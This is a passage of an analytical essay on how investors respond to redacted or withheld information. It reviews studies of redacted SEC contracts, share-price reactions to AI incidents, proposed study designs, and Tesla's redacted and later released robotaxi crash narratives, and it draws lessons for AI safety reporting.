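Unravelling also requires investors to treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in an experimental game where a sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders revealed good information and withheld bad information, as the theory predicts, but many receivers were not suspicious enough when the sender revealed nothing.

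The senders' stated beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and they withheld more when they expected to get away with it. In the example with free disclosure, suppose investors pay 30 for a silent firm. Every firm worth less than 30 will then stay silent. These firms are worth 15 on average, so investors pay twice what they should.

Receivers were not sceptical enough when they did not get repeated feedback. Professional investors do get some feedback, because a company's results eventually show whether it was hiding something. They also seem to penalise companies when they can see that information is being withheld. *No disclosure*, a conference abstract on redacted filings, cites earlier research in which investors reacted negatively when managers refused to give information requested on conference calls. Feedback on AI safety is much scarcer, since outsiders rarely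 learn what a developer left out of a system card.

### What companies redact from contracts

US listed companies must include their important contracts in their SEC filings. They can black out a passage if it is not material to investors and disclosing it would harm the company competitively. Typical redactions cover prices, trade secrets and payments due when a project reaches a milestone. In one contract for the sale of an aloe vera gel, the company blacked out the prices, the quantities and details of the ingredients.

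The two conditions tend to conflict. If a competitor could use a supplier's prices to take away its customers, investors would probably want to know those prices too. Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022), in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, call the conditions "inherently contradictory".

Until April 2019, a company that wanted to redact part of a filing had to send the SEC a confidential treatment request identifying the text and explaining why it wanted to withhold it. SEC staff could approve the request, reject it or tell the company to restore some passages. The SEC's staff guidance, *Confidential Treatment Applications Submitted Pursuant to Rules 406 and 24b-2*, says that filers may not omit material information even if they have always treated it as confidential. But the staff don't question a company's judgment when the filing and the application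 make clear that the redacted text is immaterial.

A redacted contract conceals less than the silence described in the theory. Fei (2019), in *Nondisclosure and analyst behavior*, calls it a "known unknown" because readers can see that something is missing and usually what kind of thing it is. A reader of the aloe vera contract knows that the missing item is a price. Investors can look for the missing information elsewhere, for example by asking the company's customers.

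### Trading costs and slower prices

Researchers first asked whether redactions make a share harder to trade. A dealer buys shares at one price and sells them at a slightly higher one, and the difference is the bid-ask spread. Part of the spread protects the dealer against people who know more about the company. If a redaction leaves outsiders less informed than insiders, that part should grow.

*Redacted Disclosure* (Verrecchia and Weber, 2006) found that investors did treat redactions as bad news. When companies redacted contracts, the part of the bid-ask spread that protects dealers against better-informed traders rose, investors traded the shares less, and smaller trades were enough to move the price. Companies were more likely to redact if they faced strong competition or were losing money, and less likely when they were issuing long-term debt. According to Fei, the sample was limited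 to small firms in 2001. Few analysts and journalists follow small firms, so a missing price in a contract may matter more for them than for a company the size of Alphabet.

Fei compared companies whose redactions the SEC had approved since May 2008 with similar companies that didn't redact. More analysts followed the redacting companies, but the analysts' earnings forecasts were less accurate and varied more. Share prices also moved more when analysts published reports on these companies. Investors apparently wanted help working out the missing information, which analysts could provide only partly.

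Thompson and colleagues studied how quickly share prices adjusted after companies filed redacted or complete contracts. According to *Redacted*, a summary from SMU Cox, the business school where Yoon works, they took filings with contracts attached from January 2007 to April 2019 and followed each company's share price for 253 trading days, about a year. If two shares both end the year 10% higher, the one that made most of its gain in the first month had faster "price discovery". Price discovery was significantly slower after companies filed redacted contracts than after they filed complete ones.

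Higher trading costs and slower price adjustment show that investors lacked information they needed, but not that the information was bad, since share prices can be slow to rise as well as to fall.

*Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* also examined trading by insiders, such as directors and senior managers, who would know what was under the redactions. Their purchases and sales both increased significantly just after a redacted filing, which suggests that the hidden terms were not as unimportant as the rules require. Companies often bar insiders from trading before an announcement, which could produce a burst of trading afterwards, but insiders traded more after redacted contracts than after unredacted ones. Since insiders bought as well as sold, the hidden terms were probably good news at some companies and bad news at others.

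In a later study, Bao, Gong and Su treat insiders' purchases as a way to signal confidence in the company. Their sales look more self-interested, because they were associated with higher profits over the next six months. Those profits were higher still when the contract concerned research, licences or royalties, or when the company had private bad news or trade secrets.

### Redactions that concealed bad news

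In two quarters of 2017, Tesla lost $955 million and made almost 3,000 redactions in its filings. The timing looks suspicious, though Tesla may simply have signed many sensitive contracts. In *Do firms redact information from material contracts to conceal bad news?*, Bao, Kim and Su (2022) examined whether redactions coincide with bad news across many companies.

The researchers first needed a sign that managers knew something bad before the public did. They used short selling, in which investors borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. Short sellers research companies closely and often know much of what managers know. The researchers removed the part of short selling that had ordinary explanations and used the rest as a measure of hidden bad news.

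The researchers describe their checks on the measure in an article for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a Columbia Law School site. When the measure was high, the company's shares later did worse than the market would predict. Its insiders bought fewer shares on balance, and the company bought back less of its own stock. It was also more likely to have published accounts that it later had to revise downwards. The measure seems to detect bad news, though it doesn't show what the news was.

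Companies with a high reading filed more confidential treatment requests in the following quarter, even after the researchers controlled for how much competition each company faced. The link was stronger where managers had more to gain, because the chief executive's pay depended more on the share price, and less to fear, because the risk of lawsuits was lower and large institutional investors monitored the company less closely.

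The companies that filed more redaction requests had a greater risk of a share price crash in the next year. Such crashes can happen when bad news builds up in private and then comes out all at once. Most of the extra risk came from requests made when the measure was high. Those requests also preceded weaker profits and share returns, while requests made when the measure was low preceded stronger profits and returns. Bao and colleagues conclude that some redactions hide bad news while others protect real secrets.

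This is evidence about why managers redact, not how investors respond. If investors had fully priced in the bad news when they saw the redactions, little would have been left to cause a crash. The later falls suggest that investors, much like the receivers in the experiment, were not sceptical enough of the companies that were hiding bad news.

The study infers what the redactions covered from how the companies performed later. A struggling company might attract short sellers and also have a good reason to keep its prices from competitors. Verrecchia and Weber found that loss-making companies redact more, but those companies could be hiding bad news from investors or protecting their prices.

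### Redactions that investors welcomed

Lee (2016), in *Nondisclosure*, found that investors and financial analysts reacted favourably when companies used the SEC's confidential treatment process to redact information. They reacted more favourably when the information was more likely to be a real secret, such as research and development. The redacting companies were also more profitable than their peers in the following years, so the optimism appears to have been justified on average.

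Lee's explanation is that the SEC's review made the company's reason for redacting believable. Investors would normally discount a company's claim that it is protecting a trade secret, because any company can say that. The claim is harder to dismiss when a government agency has read the hidden text and agreed. Investors can also infer from the approval that the company has something worth copying, but not how much the secret is worth, and Lee found that analysts searched harder for private information after a redaction.

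The type of contract matters too. *Mandatory disclosure and acquisition* (Griffin, Hong and colleagues, 2022) cites a later version of Lee's work, which found that shares fell relative to the market when companies asked to redact employment contracts. An executive's contract is unlikely to contain a product secret, and redacting it makes it harder for shareholders to object to the pay. Investors seem to judge a redaction by what it could plausibly be protecting.

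Fei cites research showing that companies that redacted contracts when they first sold shares to the public had to offer those shares at a steeper discount to what the market then paid. In *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016), the same researchers report that these companies had higher profitability and sales growth than their industry peers over the next three years. Investors wanted a lower price because of the uncertainty, even though the redacted information turned out to be worth protecting.

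Buyers of whole companies behave in a similar way. Griffin, Lee and colleagues studied 12,728 company-years between 2009 and 2019. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's redactions over three years was associated with a 41% higher likelihood of becoming a takeover target. Redactions in research and licence contracts accounted for most of the effect, which suggests that bidders were drawn to the hidden technology. But takeovers of redacting companies took longer to complete, and buyers paid 7.86% lower valuations than for other targets.

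Redaction was not random in any of these studies. Companies with valuable secrets are more likely to redact, and they would probably have grown faster anyway. Griffin and colleagues matched redacting companies with similar ones that didn't redact, but researchers can match companies only on characteristics they can measure. The better performance of redacting companies therefore shows what kind of company redacts, but not how much redacting helped.

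### How both results can hold

Lee measured how investors reacted when companies redacted, while Bao and colleagues followed what happened afterwards. Investors can be right on average to welcome redactions but badly wrong about some companies.

In a hypothetical example, 200 companies all want to redact a contract. Half have a valuable secret and are worth 80 each, and the other half have bad news and are worth 20 each. Investors can't tell them apart, so they start by paying 50 for each.

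Now suppose that the SEC approves every request from a company with a secret and rejects 75 of the 100 from companies with bad news. That leaves 125 approved redactions, and investors work out their average value:

(100 × 80 + 25 × 20) ÷ 125 = 68

An approved redaction raises a company's share price from 50 to 68, which matches the favourable reaction Lee reports. But 25 of the companies are worth only 20, and their shares will crash from 68 to that value when the news comes out. Shares in the companies with real secrets will rise from 68 to 80. Someone who studied the same companies a year later would find, as Bao and colleagues did, that redactions preceded both the best and the worst results.

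The higher trading costs are also consistent with this. A dealer quoting a price of 68 knows that the share is worth either 80 or 20 and that insiders know which. The dealer needs a wider spread to cover the risk of buying from someone who knows it is worth 20.

The explanation depends on the SEC rejecting bad-news requests more often than good ones, and some evidence suggests it did. *SEC Confidential Treatment Orders* found that companies in greater need of monitoring received more scrutiny and were less likely to get all their redactions approved. It also found that companies with more valuable secrets received longer protection. Griffin and colleagues found that companies the SEC had told to amend their redactions were less likely to attract a takeover bid, while other redacting companies were more likely to. They cite earlier research that linked those amendments to managers hiding bad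 news.

The scrutiny also extended beyond the contracts. Kolev, Lee and Neamtiu found that companies that redacted received more comment letters, in which SEC staff question a filing, and took longer to resolve them. This gave managers who wanted to avoid attention a reason not to request redactions that would look doubtful.

### What changed in 2019

On 2 April 2019 the SEC began letting companies redact contracts without applying first. In the 2015 FAST Act, Congress had told the agency to simplify its disclosure rules. According to Thompson Coburn's *SEC adopts new procedure for confidential treatment requests and extensions* (2019), companies may still redact only terms that are immaterial and would cause competitive harm if disclosed. They now decide for themselves which terms qualify, but the SEC may check afterwards and ask for more information.

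Readers can still see where text has been redacted. KMK Law's *Procedures for exhibit redactions and confidential treatment extensions* lists the required signs: a mark in the filing's list of exhibits, a statement on the contract itself and brackets wherever text is missing. Because the rule removed advance vetting but kept these signs, it is a useful test of how much the vetting mattered.

If vetting had kept out many redactions that hid bad news, companies should have started redacting more, and investors should have started trusting redactions less. In the invented group, redactions would rise from 125 to 200, and a redacting company's price would fall back from 68 to 50.

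Thompson and colleagues found that redactions became 23% more frequent. Insider trading around redacted filings also became more pronounced, which suggests that the hidden terms mattered more than before, or that insiders felt freer to use them. But price discovery did not slow any further. They conclude that less oversight may not be in investors' interests.

The increase in redactions is ambiguous. The companies most likely to start redacting after the change were profitable, spent heavily on research and filed many contracts. These companies have the most secrets to protect, and having to apply may previously have deterred some of them. If the increase came mainly from companies hiding bad news, those companies would probably have been weaker, and price discovery would probably have slowed. Comparing the periods before and after the rule also picks up anything else that changed around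 2019.

Santa Clara University's *Research from Professor Kim outlines how new SEC rules on redacted material* presents the work of Bao and colleagues as evidence against the new rule. But their study counted confidential treatment requests, which the rule made unnecessary. It shows that some managers hid bad news even when they had to ask the SEC first. In their own article, the researchers say only that the new process may give companies more opportunities to hide bad news.

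The most direct test would compare how share prices reacted to redactions before and after April 2019. Lee's dissertation could not do this because it came out three years before the change. The 2019 change is therefore decent evidence that vetting limited how often companies redacted, but weak evidence about whether vetting made investors trust redactions.

Companies could make up for redacted details by disclosing more elsewhere. Barth, Landsman and colleagues (2022), in *Does Voluntary Non-earnings Disclosure Substitute for Redacted Proprietary Contract Information?*, suggest that forecasts and other statements about earnings may be too general to do this, especially when the redacted terms come from research and licence contracts. For example, an investor who knows next year's expected profit doesn't know what a licence costs or when it expires.

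### What carries over to AI safety reports

The evidence on redacted contracts applies directly to AI developers. A listed developer that rents computing power or licenses its model to a search engine may redact some of the contract's terms. Investors should expect those redactions to hide both secrets and problems, and the SEC no longer checks in advance which is which.

A redacted price is usually one term of a contract that readers can otherwise see, and a competitor could obviously use it. A redacted passage in a system card might instead conceal a method of attack, a disappointing test score or a break-in at another company. Disclosing the score might embarrass the developer without helping any competitor, so Lee's result for research contracts is a poor guide to how investors would treat its redaction. The negative reaction to hidden employment contracts may be a better guide, because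 investors could see little reason for that secrecy except the managers' own interests.

Investigations that companies kept quiet are a closer comparison for AI safety incidents than redacted contract terms, because they are events. *Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (Blackburne, Kepler and colleagues, 2020) examines SEC investigations that investors often didn't know about. Insiders sold far more shares when the investigation would end badly, and they earned abnormal returns by doing so. Unlike a redaction, the omission wasn't marked with brackets, so outside investors had no reason to notice it and couldn't penalise the company for it.

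Investors could see the blacked-out name in the invented developer's system card and would probably ignore it, but they would have no sign of the February break-ins. Even contracts can have unmarked gaps. Saavedra, who collected loan agreements by hand, found that they often refer to separate, confidential fee letters. This may break the SEC's rules where the agreement doesn't reveal that anything is missing.

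Investors' favourable reaction to redactions also depended on an official having read the hidden text. Developers in California and New York don't need an official's approval to redact their published safety frameworks. This resembles the SEC's system after 2019, and nothing in the contract studies suggests that investors should take a redaction made without approval as good news. An outside evaluator with access to the full text could take on the SEC's former role if it were free to object in public.

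A private developer such as OpenAI has no public share price that could change after a redaction, and a blacked-out line in a Google system card would hardly move Alphabet's. Private investors may be able to demand the full text before they invest, but the public wouldn't learn what they found or how they responded.

Investors' reactions also don't show whether a safety redaction was right. In Verrecchia's model, the firm bears the cost of disclosure. But if a developer publishes how its model broke into a server, much of the harm may fall on other companies with the same weakness. Redacting those details to protect them could leave the developer's value unchanged, or lower it if investors suspect something worse. The developer's share price could also rise because a redaction hides a danger to the public, as long as the danger stays secret.

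If developers published how much testing they did, their silence would be easier to judge, and it would be harder for them to look safe by testing less. A system card could also state how many incidents the developer found and how many it left out, without revealing any attack methods. A reader who knew a developer had monitored every run and withheld three incidents would know which questions to ask. In Dye's model, investors pay 41 for a silent firm when half of all firms have nothing to disclose, but 24 when only a tenth have nothing to disclose. Far more firms also decide to speak in the second case.

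## How share prices respond to AI incidents

Withholding news of an incident can protect a company's share price only if investors would have reacted to it. Event studies suggest that shares fall after AI failures, but the samples are small and the size of a typical fall is uncertain. Researchers have also studied whether investors value companies less because of the risk of a failure, before one happens.

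### Pricing the risk in advance

Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied how investors responded when the dangers of AI became more prominent, rather than when a particular system failed. Their main event is the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which they expected to make investors more worried about companies likely to use AI carelessly.

The researchers identified those companies using environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings that the ratings firm MSCI had issued before the release. The social part of a rating covers matters such as data privacy and product safety. Companies with low ratings later suffered more cyberattacks and data breaches, so the ratings seem to partly reflect how well a company manages these risks. The researchers excluded technology companies to focus on businesses that use AI rather than develop it.

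Abnormal returns, added up over the 12 trading days starting the day before the release, averaged -2.9% for the fifth of companies with the lowest ratings and about 1% for the fifth with the highest.

Their explanation starts with a simple model of the chance that a company has an incident:

p = p₀ + η × z × (1 − s)²

Here *p₀* is a background risk, *z* is how heavily the company uses AI, and *s* is how well it manages social risks. Both *z* and *s* run from 0 to 1. The last term, *η*, sets how strongly AI use raises the risk. The table uses invented values of 1% for *p₀* and 10% for *η*.

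| Chance of an incident | Poor risk management (s = 0.2) | Good risk management (s = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Light AI use (z = 0.2) | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Heavy AI use (z = 0.8) | 6.1% | 1.3% |

Poor management adds about one percentage point to the risk for a company that uses little AI, but almost five for a heavy user. The share prices followed the same pattern. Companies with the lowest ratings and high exposure to AI had returns 4.8 points worse than other companies. Ratings alone made no significant difference once the researchers allowed for this combination. The social part of the rating mattered most, particularly the scores for data privacy and security.

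Analysts did not cut their profit forecasts more for low-rated companies than for high-rated ones. But options that pay out after a steep fall in the share price became relatively more expensive for low-rated companies. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors wanted more compensation for the risk of a rare, severe loss.

They found a similar pattern when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, a decision that press reports linked to disagreements over safety. OpenAI had no listed shares, so they looked at companies that might use AI. Over three days, companies rated one standard deviation higher had abnormal returns about 0.5 points higher.

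Each of these tests relies on a single date, so any other news that hurt low-rated, AI-heavy companies at the time could have produced the same result. Over 2023 and 2024, buying low-rated shares and betting against high-rated ones earned about 55% among companies with high AI exposure, compared with 16% among those with low exposure. Ceccarelli and Wang see this as investors' reward for carrying the extra risk. It could also mean that investors had overreacted to ChatGPT, although prices showed no reversal in the first month. The researchers don't claim to have established a new risk factor that markets price.

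### When an AI service fails

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. It finds that the failures reduced the companies' value. Shares fell further at small companies than at large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Failures of accuracy had the largest effect, followed by safety, privacy and fairness.

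That order makes sense if investors mainly care about what a failure costs the company. Customers who get wrong answers can leave or ask for their money back, but a job applicant rejected by a biased system may never find out why.

The growing damage is harder to explain. Investors may have become more worried about AI, but companies may also have begun using it for more important work, so that each failure costs more.

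The average fall in share price is based on 120 failures that could be studied only because they had become public, and such failures are probably worse than most.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger estimate, an average short-term cumulative abnormal return of −21.04% for the five US companies studied. That loss is about 120 times as large as the one in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* (Keil, Martin and Schiereck), which found an average return of −0.176% over three days for 526 ordinary AI announcements by large European companies.

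Five companies are too few for a general estimate, because one of them could account for most of the average. If one bank lost 85% and the other four lost 5% each, the average would be 21%. Without the first bank, it would be 5%. A bank might also have had other troubles when its AI failed. Durongkadej and colleagues found that companies with incidents had weaker cash flows and a higher bankruptcy risk than companies without. The incidents may have caused those problems, but struggling companies may also spend less on checking their systems.

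Ordinary price movements make small samples less reliable too. Suppose a share typically moves 2% a day for reasons unrelated to AI. Over three days, independent movements of that size add up to about 3.5%, because they partly cancel out:

2% × √3 ≈ 3.5%

Averaging over *n* unrelated incidents divides this noise by √*n*. With five incidents, the noise is about 1.5%, so researchers would struggle to detect an average fall smaller than about 3%. With 120 incidents, it is about 0.3%, and they could detect a fall of roughly 0.6%. A 21% loss is far too large to dismiss as ordinary noise, but the calculation can't show that the five companies resemble any others.

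Research on cyberattacks has larger samples than research on AI incidents, but its findings are still uncertain. Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024) studied cyber incidents at listed companies from 2012 to 2022 and found abnormal returns similar to those in earlier work. However, the average effect of cyber incidents can lose its statistical significance when researchers correct for biases in the usual calculations, which may treat each incident as separate evidence even when the companies' shares tend to move together. Studies of AI failures face the same problem.

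### Whether an earlier warning softens the fall

A company that has already warned investors about an AI risk might expect its shares to fall less when something goes wrong. One reason is that investors may have priced the risk in. For example, suppose a company is worth 100 without an incident and 80 after one. If investors think there is a 5% chance of an incident, they deduct 1 in advance and pay 99, so the price falls by 19 when it happens. If they had thought the chance was 50%, they would have paid 90 and the price would have fallen by only 10.

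A vague sentence in a risk factors section is unlikely to raise investors' estimate of the chance of an incident from 5% to 50%. Pricing in can therefore explain only a slightly smaller fall in the share price if the incident was rare and the loss comes entirely from that one event. It can explain more if investors sell because an incident makes them expect others. They would learn less from an incident at a company whose warnings had already convinced them its systems were unreliable.

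Investors seem to value companies that warn about AI. Wang and Yen's *Does AI bring value to firms?* (2023) found higher share prices at companies that disclosed AI risk factors, especially about regulation and security. Warnings about business operations were linked to higher prices only at companies that managed their information technology better. Wang and Yen suggest that investors reward companies for being aware of their risks. Their result concerns the general level of share prices, and a higher price could still fall just as far after an incident.

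Companies that disclose may also differ in ways that affect how far their shares fall. According to a research summary on Oxford Law Blogs (2024), companies that disclose AI initiatives tend to be larger, younger and more highly valued. If the same is true of companies that warn about AI risks, their shares could fall less because of their size alone, since Song and colleagues found that large companies lose less after a failure. Warnings could then be correlated with smaller falls even if no investor had read them.

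Comparing the falls in each company's share price before and after it added an AI warning would remove the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as size. But most companies added their warnings after ChatGPT's release, as AI failures were becoming more damaging to share prices. A warning might therefore seem to make the next fall worse only because later falls tended to be larger.

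The comparison is also getting harder because most large US companies now warn about AI. However, their warnings cover different risks. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 38% of S&P 500 companies mentioned reputational risk from AI and 20% mentioned cybersecurity. Researchers could therefore compare companies that warned about the type of failure that later occurred with those that warned only about other types.

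### Why the effect of redaction is hard to measure

Measuring how investors react to a redacted incident report is harder still, because they often hear about the incident from the press first. Suppose a newspaper had revealed the invented freight company break-in on 20 March and the developer's shares had fallen 2%. When the developer filed its vague account in May, the price might not have moved. A researcher who looked only at May could wrongly conclude that investors didn't care about the break-in.

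Extending the event window back to March would include the newspaper story, but also about 40 trading days of other news. Under the same assumption of 2% a day, ordinary movements over that period would come to about 13%, which would make the 2% fall hard to detect. The newspaper might also have published the details that the developer later withheld, leaving investors with little to guess about.

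The effect of an AI incident is hard to detect in the share prices of the very large companies that run many of the most widely used AI systems. An incident that costs $200 million in fines, refunds and lost sales would take 0.01% off the value of a company worth $2 trillion, whose shares could move 2% on an ordinary day. Even if investors priced the incident perfectly, nobody could see it in the share price. The same loss would remove a fifth of the value of a company worth $1 billion, but small companies rarely develop frontier models.

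OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares for most of the period covered by incident records. Even now, Anthropic's trading history is too short for an event study. Ceccarelli and Wang required at least 70 trading days of past returns, which Anthropic will not have until March 2027. Shares of listed investors such as Amazon are a poor substitute because a stake in a developer is only a small part of those companies' value.

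The choice of benchmark can also distort the results. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), by the economic consultancy Brattle, warns that one company's news can move the shares of competitors and of companies in other industries. If a developer's shares fall 3% after an incident and its rivals gain customers, an index of AI companies might rise 1%. The developer's loss would then look like 4% when measured against that index. But if investors decided that every developer was now riskier, the index would fall and the loss would look too small. Durongkadej and colleagues found this second kind of spillover, with the wider financial industry losing 0.13% over three days.

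### A study that could answer the question

A direct test would need hundreds of comparable incidents at many listed companies, and a rule that required some redacted reports to be published in full while others stayed redacted. Compulsory reports would be the best source because companies have less say over which incidents appear in them. In *Impact of cybersecurity incidents on stock prices*, Ostertág and Stanek used the compulsory SEC filings that companies make after cyber incidents. They found a measurable effect on share prices and also tested price movements against a benchmark for each company's sector.

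Suppose a regulator publishes redacted incident reports from listed companies. A new rule then requires the full text whenever an incident affects more than 1,000 people, while reports of smaller incidents stay redacted. Researchers could compare the average abnormal return after full reports with the average after redacted ones.

| Average three-day abnormal return | Before the rule | After the rule | Change (percentage points) |
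|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents whose reports the rule opens | −0.6% | −1.7% | −1.1 |
| Incidents whose reports stay redacted | −0.6% | −0.7% | −0.1 |

The second row shows that investors reacted slightly more harshly to incidents in general. Subtracting that change from the change in the first row leaves one percentage point as the effect of publishing the full text. The comparison works only if reactions to large and small incidents would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers could make this assumption more likely to hold by studying incidents just above and just below the cut-off.

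In this example, the full text made investors sell more, so they had not been suspicious enough of the redactions. If prices had fallen less after the rule, investors would have been assuming something worse than the truth. An average change of zero would be ambiguous, because the hidden passages might have been unimportant, or good surprises at some companies might have cancelled out bad ones at others. Researchers could distinguish these two explanations by checking whether individual share prices moved further in both directions once the full text was available.

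The study would need a large sample because it compares four averages, each with its own noise. With the same 2% daily movements, researchers would need about 190 incidents in each of the four groups, or roughly 770 in total, to detect an effect of one percentage point. Detecting an effect of 0.3 points would take about 8,500 incidents in total. Allmendinger and colleagues matched far fewer incidents than that with securities filings, and many of those involved companies so large that their shares would barely respond.

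Companies might also write their reports differently if they knew the public would read them, so a worse share-price reaction could come from the changed writing rather than from the lifted redactions. To avoid this, a regulator could release the full text of reports filed before anyone proposed the rule. The incidents would already be old news, so any price movement on the release date would mostly reflect the passages that had been hidden. Releasing the reports on many different dates would keep one day's market news from affecting them all.

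The FDA's release of millions of hidden device reports in June 2019 partly fits this design, because manufacturers had filed the reports expecting them to stay out of the public database. But the FDA released them together, and journalists had already revealed that they existed.

No rule of this kind covers the AI incident reports that California and New York keep confidential. Strauss and colleagues propose a new securities filing for AI incidents, which would give researchers more dated reports from listed companies but would not make public any reports that are already confidential. Tesla's crash reports are a closer case because some of their redactions were removed, but one company can't provide hundreds of comparable incidents.

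## Withheld details in automated vehicle crash reports

Tesla redacted its descriptions of 17 robotaxi crashes in Austin, Texas, and later released them. AI software normally drives these cars, so the crash reports are AI incident reports. By comparing the redacted and full versions, readers can check the guesses people made while the text was missing and see whether it contained anything that needed protecting.

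### What companies must report

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires these reports under a Standing General Order it issued in June 2021. The order applies only to manufacturers and operators that the agency names, of which there were 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

These companies must report certain crashes if an automated driving system or a Level 2 driver-assistance system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but a human must supervise it constantly. Tesla's robotaxis use an automated driving system. Despite its name, the Full Self-Driving feature in its customers' cars is a Level 2 system, as is Autopilot.

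The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash within five days of learning that someone was killed or taken to hospital, an air bag went off, or a pedestrian or cyclist was hit. Companies report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly. Fines for late, incomplete or untruthful reports can reach $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations, far above California's limit for frontier AI developers.

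The 2025 amendment also reduced what companies must report. Consumer Reports noted that a driver-assistance crash no longer has to be reported just because a car was towed. A robotaxi operator doesn't have to report damage of up to $1,000 when another vehicle hits its car and nobody is hurt. Companies also no longer file a report for a month without crashes, so readers can't tell a crash-free month from a missing report.

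NHTSA publishes individual crash reports every month, whereas California keeps its AI incident reports confidential. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold only three fields as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative, a free-text description of the crash. To redact part of a narrative, a company must put brackets around the words it wants to hide. The order calls for "narrowly tailored" confidentiality claims, but Tesla redacted the whole narrative every time.

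### When a crash description is confidential

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Its Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that it obtained from someone outside the government.

The leading case on what "confidential" means is *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the government how much each store received in food stamp payments. The Supreme Court rejected a test used by many courts, which required proof that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court didn't decide whether such an assurance is always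 necessary.

NHTSA cites this ruling in its order when it tells companies that they have no assurance of privacy for any field except the three they may claim as confidential. Tesla could argue that it always keeps its crash narratives private. Competitors' publication of theirs doesn't defeat that argument, because the test concerns how the owner treats its own information.

Under a 2016 amendment, agencies must still generally foresee harm from disclosure before they use an exemption. Tesla argued that it would "suffer financial harm" if its crash data became public because competitors could use the data to judge its progress, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*.

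Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, information that a company properly claims as confidential stays confidential until the agency's chief counsel decides whether it qualifies. The order sets no deadline for that decision, so a weak claim can keep a crash narrative hidden for as long as the claim is undecided.

### What the 17 narratives described

For most of a year, Tesla was the only robotaxi operator that fully redacted the narratives in its crash reports, while Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility described their crashes. In May 2026, Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles and often criticises Tesla, reported that Tesla had filed updated versions of all its older reports with readable narratives. The crashes occurred between July 2025 and March 2026, and every car had an employee on board as a safety monitor.

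The table sorts the 17 crashes by what Tesla wrote about them.

| What happened | Crashes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the car | 8 | An SUV crept into the back of it at a red light; a city bus sideswiped it |
| A dog ran into the car | 1 | The car slowed and steered away, and the dog ran off |
| The automated system hit an object or parked vehicle | 5 | A metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole, a kerb and a tow truck |
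| A tyre burst on uneven pavement | 1 | The flat tyre touched a kerb as the car pulled over |
| A remote operator was driving | 2 | A metal fence at 8 mph; a construction barricade at 9 mph |

Which group a crash belongs in is partly a matter of judgment. A better system might have avoided the uneven pavement, for example. The most serious injury happened when an SUV rear-ended a robotaxi that was creeping forward in a turning lane, and the safety monitor later sought medical care. The SUV's driver may have been at fault, but Electrek asks whether overcautious driving makes such collisions more likely. The reporting rules also leave out some minor collisions caused by other drivers, so other drivers may cause a larger share of collisions than the reports show.

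All 17 accounts come from Tesla, and at least one had no confirmation from an outside investigator. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043*, a copy of the federal record on a site that tracks robotaxis, lists the investigating agency for the barricade crash as "None".

The published text may also be incomplete. Tesla began that updated narrative by stating that it "only removes confidential or personally identifying information". Electrek took the release to mean that Tesla had dropped its confidentiality claims, but the statement could also mean that Tesla deleted sensitive details and published the rest. If so, Tesla replaced a marked redaction with an unmarked omission. The public, unlike NHTSA, can't compare the two versions to check.

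The crash narratives Tesla did publish contain little that looks like a trade secret. A competitor learns almost nothing about Tesla's software from a description of a bus hitting a stationary car. The narratives also show where the system got stuck and how remote operators helped it, which might interest a rival, but Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that Tesla had already told lawmakers that remote operators could drive the cars. Tesla could at least have published the narratives in which its car was standing still. The theory of silence would also predict that Tesla would publish them, since a company benefits from showing that its news is harmless.

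### What people had guessed

People could still draw conclusions from the crash reports even though the narratives were blank. By February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes, and its cars had driven roughly 800,000 paid miles. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) cited Electrek's estimate of one crash every 57,000 miles and called this nearly four times the human rate. A week later, Fortune (2026) put Tesla's crash rate at eight times the human rate.

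Both comparisons used the same crashes and mileage, so they differed only in their figure for human drivers. Fortune assumed that an American driver crashes once every 500,000 miles. The other comparison found a rate four times the human one, which implies a human crash about every 230,000 miles. The human figure depends on which crashes people report, and few drivers would report touching a kerb at 2 mph.

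The narratives show that many of the events were too minor to compare with ordinary crash statistics. The average speed before impact was about 6 mph, and in six crashes the robotaxi was stationary. The narratives don't prove that the robotaxis were safer than these estimates suggested. Removing the eight crashes that other road users caused would improve Tesla's rate, but a fair comparison would also remove such crashes from the figure for human drivers.

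Other drivers caused many of these 17 crashes, as Electrek had suspected. The text doesn't support the idea that Tesla was hiding a series of grave software failures in them, though Dan O'Dowd, who runs a group that campaigns against unsafe software, told Fortune that Tesla was "terrified of the public learning how defective its software is".

Concerns about the software had some basis, though. In five of the 17 crashes, it drove into stationary objects, including a chain, a hitch and a pole. Electrek suspects that the system has trouble detecting small or unusual obstacles.

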